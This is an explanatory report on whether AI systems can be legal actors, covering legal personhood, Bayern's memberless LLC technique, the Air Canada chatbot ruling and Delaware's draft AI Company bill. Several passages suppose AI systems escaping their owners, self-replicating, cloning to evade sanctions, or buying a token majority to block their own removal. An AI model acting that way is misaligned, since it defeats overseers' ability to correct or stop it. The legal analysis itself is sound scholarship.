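# AI systems as independent legal actors: autonomy, self-replication and oversight

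## What it would take for an AI system to be a legal actor

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, answering customers or moving money, with little or no step-by-step human instruction. No legal system appears to have made an AI agent a legal person, which can hold its own rights and duties, as a human or a company can. When an AI agent buys or sells something, someone else is legally the buyer or seller. Two current debates depend on a few legal ideas that are older than computers. One concerns draft laws in Delaware and Argentina that in 2026 proposed companies managed by AI systems. The other is among scholars, over what should happen when an AI system keeps running after its owner has died or vanished.

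### Legal personhood as a bundle

*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) defines legal personhood as a recognised ability to hold rights and obligations. The rights include owning property, opening a bank account and suing in court. The obligations include paying taxes, keeping contracts and answering for negligence. Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against AI personhood, but the definition is not partisan.

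A legal person need not hold every legal right and duty. Children are legal persons, yet they need a guardian to make contracts or start a lawsuit for them. A company can contract and sue, but it cannot marry, and EU law gives it no data protection rights. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, call this the cluster view, in which personhood is a large collection of legal roles, with the adult human as the standard case and other persons as variations on it. On the rival singularist view, anything that holds even one right or duty is a person. This would mean that laws protecting animals or trees have already made them persons, which is not how lawyers generally treat them. A statute that placed one duty on AI agents would create a new class of persons on the singularist view but would change rather little on the cluster view.

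Lawyers also divide persons into natural persons, who qualify by being human, and juristic persons, which the law creates for practical purposes and can dissolve. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) finds both kinds in the vast majority of legal systems. The Dutch East India Company became a juristic person in 1602, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017. Nobody had to show that either was conscious. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) argues for a limited form of AI personhood and accordingly separates legal agency from moral status. Animals can have moral claims on us even though they cannot sign contracts, and companies routinely sign contracts without having such claims. Whether AI systems have moral claims is a separate dispute.

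Brakel calls a company's bundle thin because it holds little more than property, contracts and the ability to sue or be sued. A human citizen's thick bundle adds political rights such as the vote and free speech. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where courts protect a good deal of corporate speech, but letting an AI system hold a bank account is still very different from letting it vote. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, argues that legislators should separate the parts of the bundle and assign only those that solve a problem. For instance, an AI system might be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

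The most limited form of legal personhood would give an AI system duties but no rights. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, set up by the European Commission, considered this option in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) and saw no practical use for it. A civil judgment requires the defendant to pay money, which an AI system could not do if it had no right to own anything.

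### Companies, members and managers

A company comes into existence when someone files papers with a public registry. From then on it owns its own property and owes its own debts. The limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible type of US company governed mainly by a private contract, the operating agreement. Its owners are called members, and whoever runs it is called the manager, who may or may not be a member.

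Limited liability is the rule that owners do not personally owe the company's debts. Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into an LLC and the LLC then loses a lawsuit for $1 million. The winner can take whatever the company has, so the owner loses the $10,000 but keeps personal assets such as a house. Courts make exceptions, known as piercing the corporate veil, mainly where someone has used the company to commit fraud or injustice. Limited liability allows a company to be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay what a court could award, even when its owners are rich.

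The law can cap an owner's losses without recognizing a second legal person. Leibo and colleagues point to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside so that a slave could do business. Roman law treated the slave as property but limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" for AI agents, made up of registered capital or insurance.

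A company has legal status but can act only through people. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this has been true of non-human legal persons for two thousand years, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, in an article whose abstract appeared in *Governing agentic AI* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The human officeholders who act for these legal persons can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents, by contrast, act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible post.

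### Three tests of emancipation

People who speak of an AI system acting "independently" may have any of three things in mind:

1. Capacity: can the system act in law, in its own name or through a company?
2. Self-support: can it obtain enough money to pay for the computing power it runs on?
3. Control: may any person lawfully direct it, replace it or end it at will?

An AI system is emancipated if it has legal capacity and no person may direct, replace or end it at will. It does not have to support itself to meet this definition, but it will not stay emancipated for long if it cannot pay for its hosting.

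Technical ability does not give an AI system legal capacity. Leibo and colleagues see no technical obstacle to an AI system that trades shares through bank accounts it controls, but in law the account and the shares belong to someone else. Chesterman notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model statute, already validates contracts made by software without recognising the software as a person. The contract binds the user, much as a written contract binds its writer despite a slip of the pen.

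On control, the words "at will" matter because a court can imprison a person or dissolve a company only for reasons and after a process, and nobody concludes that this makes the person property. An emancipated system could likewise remain subject to the courts. The word "lawfully" matters because one party can have the right to stop a system while another has the means. An owner whose AI system has escaped still has the right to stop it but no longer has the means. Leibo and colleagues distinguish an escaped system from an "orphan" system, whose guardian has disappeared. A system whose owner does not exist or cannot be found is ownerless, and it may have no legal capacity.

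### Copying the software and copying the company

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself, and obtains the computing power the copy needs, without human help. The core of a modern AI system is its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. To replicate, the system must therefore copy its weights, find a machine, start the copy and keep the machine available. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026 and warns that AI models may soon be able to do this without access to a datacentre.

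Copying an AI system does not copy a company it manages. If an AI agent that manages an LLC replicates, there are two running programs but still one LLC, with the same bank account, contracts and debts as before. Forming ten new companies takes ten filings but no new software, since one running system could manage them all. Computing power limits how many copies of the system can run, while registries, fees and identity checks limit how many companies can be formed.

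Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI agent under sanction could clone itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business set up a "phoenix company" to leave the old debts behind. Individuation, or deciding what counts as one AI system and what counts as several, is also a problem. If an operating agreement names an AI system as manager and fifty copies are running, somebody has to decide which of them can bind the company.

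### Four cases

The tests give different answers for four arrangements that people often discuss together.

| Case | Can it act in law? | Can it support itself? | May a person direct, replace or end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline chatbot | No, the airline acts | No, the airline pays | Yes, the airline |
| Company with an AI manager and a human owner | Yes, through the company | Possibly, from sales | Yes, the owner |
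| DAO | Depends on its legal form | Often, from its treasury | Usually, by a vote of token holders |
| Copy on rented servers, no known owner | No | Yes, while it can pay the rent | No known owner, but the server company can cut it off |

Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, but airline staff later told Moffatt that they could not. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference. Air Canada argued, among other things, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its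 own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

In February 2024 the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an inaccurate statement through its chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money. This reasoning did not depend on any theory of what a chatbot is. The scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work is summarised by another law firm, Jones Walker, call this "attribution without status", meaning that the law can attribute a machine's conduct to a person while the machine remains a thing. A small-claims ruling binds no other court, but this one applied quite ordinary principles.

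Suppose a person owns an LLC whose operating agreement makes an AI agent the manager. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that US rules on forming LLCs do not expressly require human agency, as Brensing recounts. The company can own property, make contracts and sue, so the system acts in law by acting for the company, much as a human chief executive does. It might even pay for its own computing out of sales. It is still not emancipated, because the owner can dismiss it or wind up the company. Delaware's draft bill keeps such an owner by requiring a single member above the AI manager. In a zero-member LLC, the last member has left and only the operating agreement governs, so the system could cease to be under an owner's control without any change to its software.

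A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, runs on rules recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share, and usually on votes by the people who hold its tokens. It is less autonomous than its name suggests, because much of it is fixed code that transfers money when set conditions are met, with no AI agent involved. If the founders registered a company, the DAO can act legally through it. If they did not, a court may decide that the token holders are partners who are personally liable for the DAO's debts. No single holder can normally end the DAO at will, but a majority often can. An AI agent could itself acquire tokens, since the blockchain requires a cryptographic key but does not check whether the holder is human. With a majority of the tokens, the agent could block its own removal in practice, although in law the votes would belong to whoever owns the agent.

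The last case comes from Leibo and colleagues. An AI system earns enough to pay its server costs, its owner dies, and years later it harms someone. The system supports itself, but it has no legal capacity, and the money it spends probably belongs to the owner's heirs, who may never have heard of it. Nobody with an owner's right to end the system is around to use it. The system is still not emancipated, because the company that rents out the servers can also stop serving it, and a court can order the company to do so.

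Leibo and colleagues borrow a remedy for such systems from maritime law. A claimant who cannot reach a shipowner can sue the ship, and the court can seize and sell it to pay the judgment. By analogy, a court could seize an AI system's funds or "arrest" its software, and they would give the system a form of legal personhood for this purpose. The analogy does not extend to personhood, because a court can sell any ship within its reach without the ship being able to own property or sign contracts. Unlike a ship, a program that has copied itself may also be in many places at once, and seizing one copy leaves the others running.

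### The law today, and the "electronic persons" proposal

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could grant an AI system legal personality, but that none is required to and none should for now. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, compared the EU, the United States and China and found that all three regulate the people and firms behind AI systems and recognise no AI system as a person. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, in 2017, but Novelli and colleagues describe this as largely symbolic, with no concrete effect on enforceable rights. Brensing notes that authorities in Australia, Britain, the United States, the EU and Switzerland rejected patent applications naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, because only a human being can be an inventor.

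Courts are unlikely to change this by themselves. Novelli and colleagues draw on an analysis of US case law on artificial entities, in which the most common condition for personhood was a basis in statute (45%). The next most common was the ability to sue and be sued (15%), which is circular because personhood confers that ability.

An AI agent cannot at present break the law, because legal duties fall on persons. The Institute for Law & AI compares telling AI systems to obey the law to telling cows to obey it. In the *Fordham Law Review*, O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents. This would make the agents "legal actors" in a narrow sense, with duties to obey the law but without personhood. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) also distinguishes having legal duties from being a legal person. No legislature has adopted the proposal.

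The best-known official proposal for something closer to personhood is in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to draft legislation. Parliament listed six options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The sixth was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also held that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Even so, 156 experts from 14 countries signed an open letter against electronic personhood.

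The Expert Group rejected legal personality for AI systems in 2019. It argued that if the law made a self-driving car liable for accidents instead of its operator, somebody would have to give the car assets or pay for its insurance. If these fell short, victims would pursue whoever benefits from the car, and if they matched what victims receive already, making the car a legal person would have been a formality. The Group concluded that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally traces back to risks that existing persons should answer for, and that new laws aimed at people should fill any gaps. The argument is persuasive for cars, which have operators, but weaker for a system that has its own money and no owner, because there may be assets to seize but nobody to sue.

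By October 2020, the European Parliament had itself moved away from the idea of giving AI systems legal personality. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it found this unnecessary and preferred to hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. The EU's later AI Act treats AI systems as products. According to Baeyaert, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 after industry resistance and weak political support.

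The Expert Group stressed that it was looking only at liability. It did not address company law and took no position on whether an AI system could sit on a company's board. Chesterman opposes AI personhood but accepts that legislators could create corporate structures for AI systems if needed, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that already apply to other companies.

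## Software in control of an ordinary company under existing law

Shawn Bayern of Florida State University has argued since 2014 that US statutes already let a person put a program in sole charge of an LLC and then leave the company. If he is right, an AI system could become emancipated today under existing laws that don't mention AI. Lawyers have disputed the argument for years, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

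The idea came from Bitcoin, which software can hold and spend without a bank account, as Bayern (2014) observed in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. A program that sold data storage could collect payments and rent its own servers, and another program could run vending machines by paying people to fill them. But neither program could own its machines or sue a supplier, because only a legal person can do these things. An LLC is a legal person, so Bayern looked for a way to put a program in charge of one.

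### Bayern's four steps

Bayern sets out the method in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). Most of the relevant provisions are in the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model statute on which more than twenty US states base their LLC laws. Section numbers below refer to its 2006 version.

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody now disputes that an LLC can have a single member.
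2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions the program determines. Section 110 lets the agreement govern the company's activities and how it conducts them.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the program runs on and any intellectual property in the program. Section 402 recognises transfers of property to an LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members. Section 701(a)(3) would normally dissolve it after 90 consecutive days in that state, so the operating agreement has to switch this rule off in advance.

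For this to work, four things must be true. An operating agreement must be able to give software control of a company's decisions. The LLC must survive the departure of its last member. The agreement must still bind the company when nobody is left to amend it. And a court that learns of the arrangement must be willing to enforce it.

Handing decisions to software is the least controversial part. A contract can make a duty depend on almost any fact provable in court, including a program's output. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* gives the example of business owners whose pay depends on a formula so complex that only software can work it out. The result binds them if the operating agreement makes it binding. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). It applies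 equally to a simple set of rules and an advanced AI system, so nobody has to decide how intelligent the program is.

The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts routinely enforce much vaguer ones, and that the founder can make this agreement as definite as necessary.

By controlling a limited liability company (LLC), a program gains a working substitute for legal personhood. Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) gives the example of a robot acquiring a house. The robot cannot hold title to the house, but an LLC can, and the robot can control what the LLC buys. The LLC can also form other LLCs and put other programs in charge of them, so Bayern has compared legal personhood to fire, which anyone who has it can pass on. Bayern means only private-law abilities, such as owning property and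 making contracts, and takes no position on free speech or other constitutional rights.

The LLC is a substitute for legal personhood and does not make the program a legal person. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) opens by accepting that autonomous systems are not legal persons under current law. The LLC holds all the rights, so the program loses the use of them if the LLC ends. Step 3 also has the odd result that the program runs the company that owns it. A creditor who won a judgment against the LLC could presumably have the program seized and sold along with the LLC's other property.

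### An LLC without members

RULLCA lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes a court's power to dissolve an LLC but not the 90-day rule. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. The official comment on the 2013 version makes that less likely, because it describes all the grounds for dissolution as default rules except dissolution by a court or by the state. New York's statute allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

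Matthew Scherer is the main critic of this reading, which he disputed in a series of blog posts and then an article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer holds that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. New York, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute also provides for a period with no members. Scherer also pointed out that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that the legislature had humans in mind. Bayern replies that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

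Other statutes go further than New York's. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding a first member. RULLCA also allows "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one.

These provisions show that an LLC can exist without members, but not that any legislature meant the condition to be permanent. A shelf LLC is meant to gain a first member, and a New York LLC whose last member has died normally gets a replacement. Bayern concedes that shelf LLCs differ from a company that software runs indefinitely. On the wording alone, Bayern has the stronger argument under RULLCA, because the drafters listed the rules they wanted to protect and left this one out. The New York argument is weaker because a "period" ordinarily ends, although nothing obvious stops an agreement from naming a very long one. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic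 Entities*, calls Bayern's reading of both statutes questionable.

Bayern has two fallbacks. One is that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while it is being wound up, which can take years, and can still own property and go to court. People who are not members can manage the winding up, and Bayern thinks an algorithm could too. But the company is supposed to be closing down, and Burri asks in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence* whether an entrepreneur should be allowed to prolong the process just to keep an AI system's company alive. It is also unclear how far such a company could make new contracts, which any continuing business would need to do.

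The other fallback uses two LLCs. The founder forms them with identical operating agreements that defer to the program, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, so no rule about memberless companies applies, yet neither has a human member. Corporate statutes often stop shares held in this circular way from voting, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. LoPucki, who wants to prevent companies like these, accepts that the two-company version works and thinks it is probably available in all or nearly all US jurisdictions. If so, the dispute over whether an LLC can have zero members matters less than the attention it has received suggests.

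### An agreement that nobody can amend

A sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time, take the profits and switch off the program. The founder therefore has to leave for the program to be free of their control. After that, nobody has a member's power to change the agreement, but it is an open question whether the agreement is still binding.

Bayern argues that modern LLC law already lets people bind themselves almost completely. Under RULLCA, an agreement can provide that amendments are valid only if an outsider approves or some condition is met. Bayern describes an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them. The founder pays 20 members to promise to vote no on everything, so at most 980 can ever agree and no new decision can pass. In a more realistic version, four members who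 all support the project agree that nobody may interfere with the program unless all four consent, and they sign separate contracts promising not to.

In his best-known comparison, Bayern asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. If the large LLC is lawful, a court that banned the empty one would achieve very little, because founders would recruit some powerless members.

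One difference is that a member of the large LLC can ask a court to dissolve it because the members are deadlocked, while an LLC with no members has nobody to make that request. Under RULLCA, the operating agreement cannot remove the court's power to dissolve the company on this ground. The difference may matter little in practice, since judges seldom dissolve a company for deadlock. A New York appeals court held that they can do so only if the company cannot operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. An LLC whose program was running smoothly would probably survive that test, as its members would be deadlocked by design.

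The harder problem may be that the agreement binds the company too rigidly. Bayern and colleagues warn that a company whose founders have left may be unable to adapt when circumstances change. It would then need to hire a programmer, and whoever reprograms the system could gain great influence over the company. Company law gives managers duties but barely addresses programmers, if at all. The programmer could therefore end up directing a company that no person has the right to direct. Delaware's 2026 draft bill avoids some of this by keeping a member above the AI manager.

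### How a court might react

According to Bayern, Scherer's broader objection is that courts would consider the result absurd and find a way to stop it, whatever the statutes literally permit. Bayern would happily abandon a literal reading that led to bad results, but replies that a judge would need a reason to intervene in an actual case, and that such a reason is harder to find than it seems.

Bayern thinks that courts should deal with fraud and other abuses when they happen and leave the company's structure alone. Suppose a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC, and they sue. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered. If the court declared the LLC invalid, it is also unclear whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money, or whether the state should auction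 the house. An online business might have completed millions of transactions by the time anyone sued, and nobody could sensibly undo them.

Bayern also argues from the history of the one-person company, which lawyers once regarded as a dubious loophole. In *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords recognised such a company as a separate legal person, although many people had believed that Parliament never intended this. One-person companies are now ordinary. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a one-person company still has an owner who can change its course. Scherer objects that a company controlled by software has no such person.

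The house example also favours Bayern's argument, because the neighbours have lost nothing. An unpaid creditor would have a better case, and so might the founder's heirs. LoPucki notes that a few courts have treated a corporation's founders as its owners when it never issued any shares, so a founder or an heir might try to take back control. LoPucki's solution is to have another company found the corporation, give up any claim to it and then dissolve, leaving nobody who could claim ownership. Bayern accepts that the state can regulate, sue or dissolve one of these LLCs like any other, and leaves open whether fraud law, which requires human intent, would work against a company with no humans in it.

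No reported decision appears to address a software-controlled LLC with no human members, and in 2017 Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British version of the technique. The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because operating agreements are private and LLCs do not usually have to file them, so a seller or a bank might deal with such a company without noticing. A founder could also name a false member. Bayern concludes that the law probably could not prevent these companies even if lawmakers wanted it to. That conclusion is about enforcement, though, and an arrangement that has gone unnoticed may still fail in a lawsuit.

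### Human directors

Corporations are less flexible than LLCs and usually must have human directors. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires each director to be a natural person, and the Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow, has a similar rule. Bayern therefore thought it impossible to create an autonomous corporation.

LoPucki disagreed. Under section 141(a), a board manages a Delaware corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's certificate of incorporation. LoPucki read this to mean that a corporation need not have a board. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. LoPucki concluded that a Delaware corporation can operate without any human taking part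 in its management.

The experiment shows that the registry will accept such a document, but not that a court would uphold it. It also put an LLC, rather than a program, in the manager's place. A program running a corporation in this way would still need an LLC to act through, so LoPucki's route builds on Bayern's. The Model Act allows a similar arrangement, because shareholders can agree to abolish the board and can themselves be companies.

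British law is stricter. Sections 154 and 155 of the Companies Act 2006 require a private company to have at least one director and a public company at least two, and at least one must be a human being, so software cannot run a British company without a human director. Parliament also passed a ban on using companies as directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, but had not brought it into force when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017.

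Requiring a human director gives courts someone to hold responsible, even if that director only approves whatever the program decides. Under Swiss law, for example, a board that properly delegates management to human managers is liable only for choosing, instructing and supervising them badly. If the board delegated to an autonomous system instead, a court might deny it that protection and treat the system's decisions as the directors' own. But a shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses, and some people would accept the job on those terms.

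### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Bayern and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the US technique in three European countries and found nothing as flexible.

The best British candidate is the limited liability partnership (LLP), which has no board. It needs two members, but both can be companies, and they can agree to adopt a program's decisions as the LLP's own. A British company acting as a member would still need a human director, so people would still be indirectly involved. In a bolder version, both members leave at the same moment. The statute makes a member personally liable for carrying on an LLP alone for more than six months, but here no member would remain to be liable. No rule automatically ends the LLP, but it would be fragile. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts, since it would have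 no members to sign them.

In Germany, scholars have argued since 1915 about the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company". A GmbH, the German limited liability company, can lose its only member if, for example, that member dies and leaves the shares to the company. A few scholars think it could then continue indefinitely, but most think it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main arguments against a permanent version is that the company would have nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that an autonomous system could make them. However, German law allows only natural persons to be directors of a GmbH, so they conclude that a human would have to remain as a chaperone.

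Swiss law requires stock corporations and limited liability companies to have members. A foundation, however, consists of assets dedicated to a purpose and never has members. Häusermann, in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, suggests that a non-profit foundation could own an autonomous system and exist to do what the system does. The foundation would need human trustees, at least three according to official guidance, and would be under permanent government supervision. The system would therefore gain a company-like legal form without becoming independent. Häusermann also doubts that ownerless companies would be very popular, because most people who set up an automated business will want a say in it.

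### Forming a company in one place and using it in another

These national differences matter less than they seem to, at least within the United States. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts decide questions about a company's governance, such as who its members are and who may manage it, using the law of the place where it was formed. The US Supreme Court said in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) that "only one State should have the authority to regulate a corporation's internal affairs". Otherwise, a company with offices in several states might have to follow a different set of voting rules for each.

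Delaware law forbids a circular arrangement in which a subsidiary votes shares that it holds in its own Delaware parent. In *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987), however, the parent was Panamanian, and Panama's law allowed such voting in limited circumstances. According to LoPucki, the Delaware Supreme Court applied Panama's law and let the Delaware subsidiary vote.

Bayern infers that the technique needs to work in only one state. A founder could form the LLC there and do business in other states, whose courts would ordinarily let the home state's law decide whether an LLC can exist without members. The LLC would have to register in each state where it did business, but registering does not ordinarily change its internal rules. LoPucki warns that states competing to register new companies would have little reason to refuse ones without members.

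The doctrine covers only governance, so an LLC from a permissive state must still obey the criminal, tax and licensing laws of the places where it operates. Other countries may also be less willing than other US states to accept such an LLC. Burri notes that countries recognise each other's companies because they assume they know the form and its purpose, and expects challenges both where a founder tries the technique and wherever the company has effects.

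### What the DAO laws recognise

Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several US states have changed their company law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. Vermont, for example, lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Such laws solve a problem for DAOs, whose token holders may otherwise be personally liable as partners. Bayern adds that an unregistered DAO could instead be an unincorporated non-profit association or have no legal status.

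Wyoming's 2021 law treats a DAO as an LLC whose founding document states that it is a DAO. As first enacted, the law allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", which sounds close to what Bayern had in mind, but only if the DAO's smart contracts, the blockchain programs that carry out its rules, could be changed later. A Wyoming DAO dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. The Marshall Islands' Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act of 2022 also lets a DAO register as an LLC.

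In both places the legal person is the registered company. The software is part of how the company makes decisions, much like the voting rules in an ordinary operating agreement. If the members replaced all the code, it would still be the same company, with the same property and debts.

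## Company forms proposed for AI managers in Delaware, Argentina and Europe

Three proposals from 2026 go further than the DAO laws and would make an AI system the company's manager. A draft bill in Delaware would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). A bill in Argentina's Senate deals with automated companies and DAOs. A European proposal from May would place an AI-run operating company under a human-controlled holding company.

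The Delaware draft deals with several questions that Bayern's technique leaves open, mostly by requiring an owner. It began in 2025, when state legislators told Delaware's AI commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test something new under supervision while the state waives some of its rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then formed a subcommittee to design a sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Her view is consistent with Bayern's technique, in which a human founder files the papers.

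The resulting text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Chapter 80 sets up the sandbox and Chapter 81 creates the AIC.

### One member, one AI manager

Whoever forms an AIC files a certificate and becomes its only member. The member can be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The member designates an AI agent as manager to run the business. The company's name must include "AIC" or the phrase it abbreviates, and its certificate must state that an AI agent manages it.

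The AIC is a legal person, but the AI agent that manages it is not. The draft extends the word "person" to AI agents only in provisions about the manager, which in practice gives the agent duties. The agent must follow the operating agreement and document every action in a signed record, but only the company and the member may enforce the agreement. O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a similar position for AI agents generally, with duties but no personhood, though here the agent has a company to act through.

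An AI agent is defined as pursuing "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision, so a system that set its own goals would seem to fall outside the definition. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, and the member may change any of these. If the company loses its manager, the member has 30 days to designate another AI agent and must run the business in the meantime.

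The member can normally dissolve the AIC too, but a founder could apparently write an operating agreement that removes this right. Section 81-205 lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the right to dissolve the company is not among them. The same section does prevent the agreement from changing the power to retrain the agent.

Under section 81-702, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, described a broader power when he told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. As the section is worded, if a supplier cheated the company, the agent would have to persuade the member to sue.

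The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but under this rule only the member can sue on the company's behalf if the member breaches them. A court-appointed receiver might bring the claim once the company is being wound up. Until then, creditors can directly enforce only one of the member's obligations, the duty to contribute capital.

### What the law would presume an AI agent knows and intends

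Many legal claims, including the fraud claims that Bayern was unsure about, depend on what somebody knew or intended. Section 81-103 of the draft uses a presumption for this, so nobody has to prove software has a mind.

The agent and the AIC are both presumed to know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. Suppose an AIC sells a factory a chemical, and the agent's training data included a regulator's warning about that chemical. The factory would not need to show that the warning affected the sale. The AIC would have to rebut the presumption, and the draft does not explain how. What a model can derive often depends on the prompt, so the parties might argue over which prompts were a fair test. "Derive" could also cover far more facts than any human manager would be expected to work out.

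The section also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If the agent sends a customer a false invoice, the law presumes that it meant to send the invoice and meant the customer to lose money. The presumption mentions only the agent, but a court would probably attribute the intent to the company too, since the manager is legally the company's agent.

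Neither presumption applies to the member, so a claimant seeking the member's own money would have to prove what the member knew or should have known.

### The capital test

Limited liability is most dangerous to outsiders when the company is judgment-proof. The draft's response is to require every AIC to be "adequately capitalized", which means that it must meet five conditions at once:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
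2. It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash and cash equivalents at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft doesn't specify one. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a lawsuit the company may lose. Money in a bank account does not count as cash if the company has pledged it as collateral.

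Suppose the minimum is $100,000. An AIC has $400,000 in assets, including $90,000 in cash, and $250,000 in liabilities. It meets the fourth condition because its assets exceed its liabilities plus the minimum, a total of $350,000. It fails the fifth, which requires $100,000 in cash, by $10,000. The company is solvent and may be trading normally, but it is not adequately capitalized.

Because of the shortfall, the member must contribute enough to restore the company's capital, in this case $10,000, and a creditor can enforce that duty on the company's behalf. The AIC could also restore the capital itself by selling $10,000 of stock for cash. Until the capital is restored, the company may not pay profits to the member. The shortfall also allows a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General to ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to dissolve the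 company, although the court may choose a milder remedy.

### What the member risks

The shortfall also removes one of the member's protections. Section 81-303 contains two separate shields, and only one of them depends on capital.

The basic shield is the limited liability of an ordinary LLC, and it remains in place when the company is $10,000 short.

The additional shield blocks two arguments that claimants use to get around the basic shield. One is that the company was a mere instrument of its owner, which is a common ground for piercing the corporate veil. The other is that the company was acting as the owner's agent, which would make the owner responsible as if they had acted personally. Neither argument is enough to make the member liable while the AIC is adequately capitalized, but a claimant may try both if it is not.

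The claimant still has to win one of these arguments to recover from the member. Suppose the AI manager negligently ruins $600,000 worth of a customer's goods when the company has $90,000 in cash. To succeed on the first argument, the customer would typically need evidence of abuse, such as a member who treated the company's bank account as their own. The agency argument may be more promising because it depends heavily on control, and the draft gives the member considerable control over how the AI manager works.

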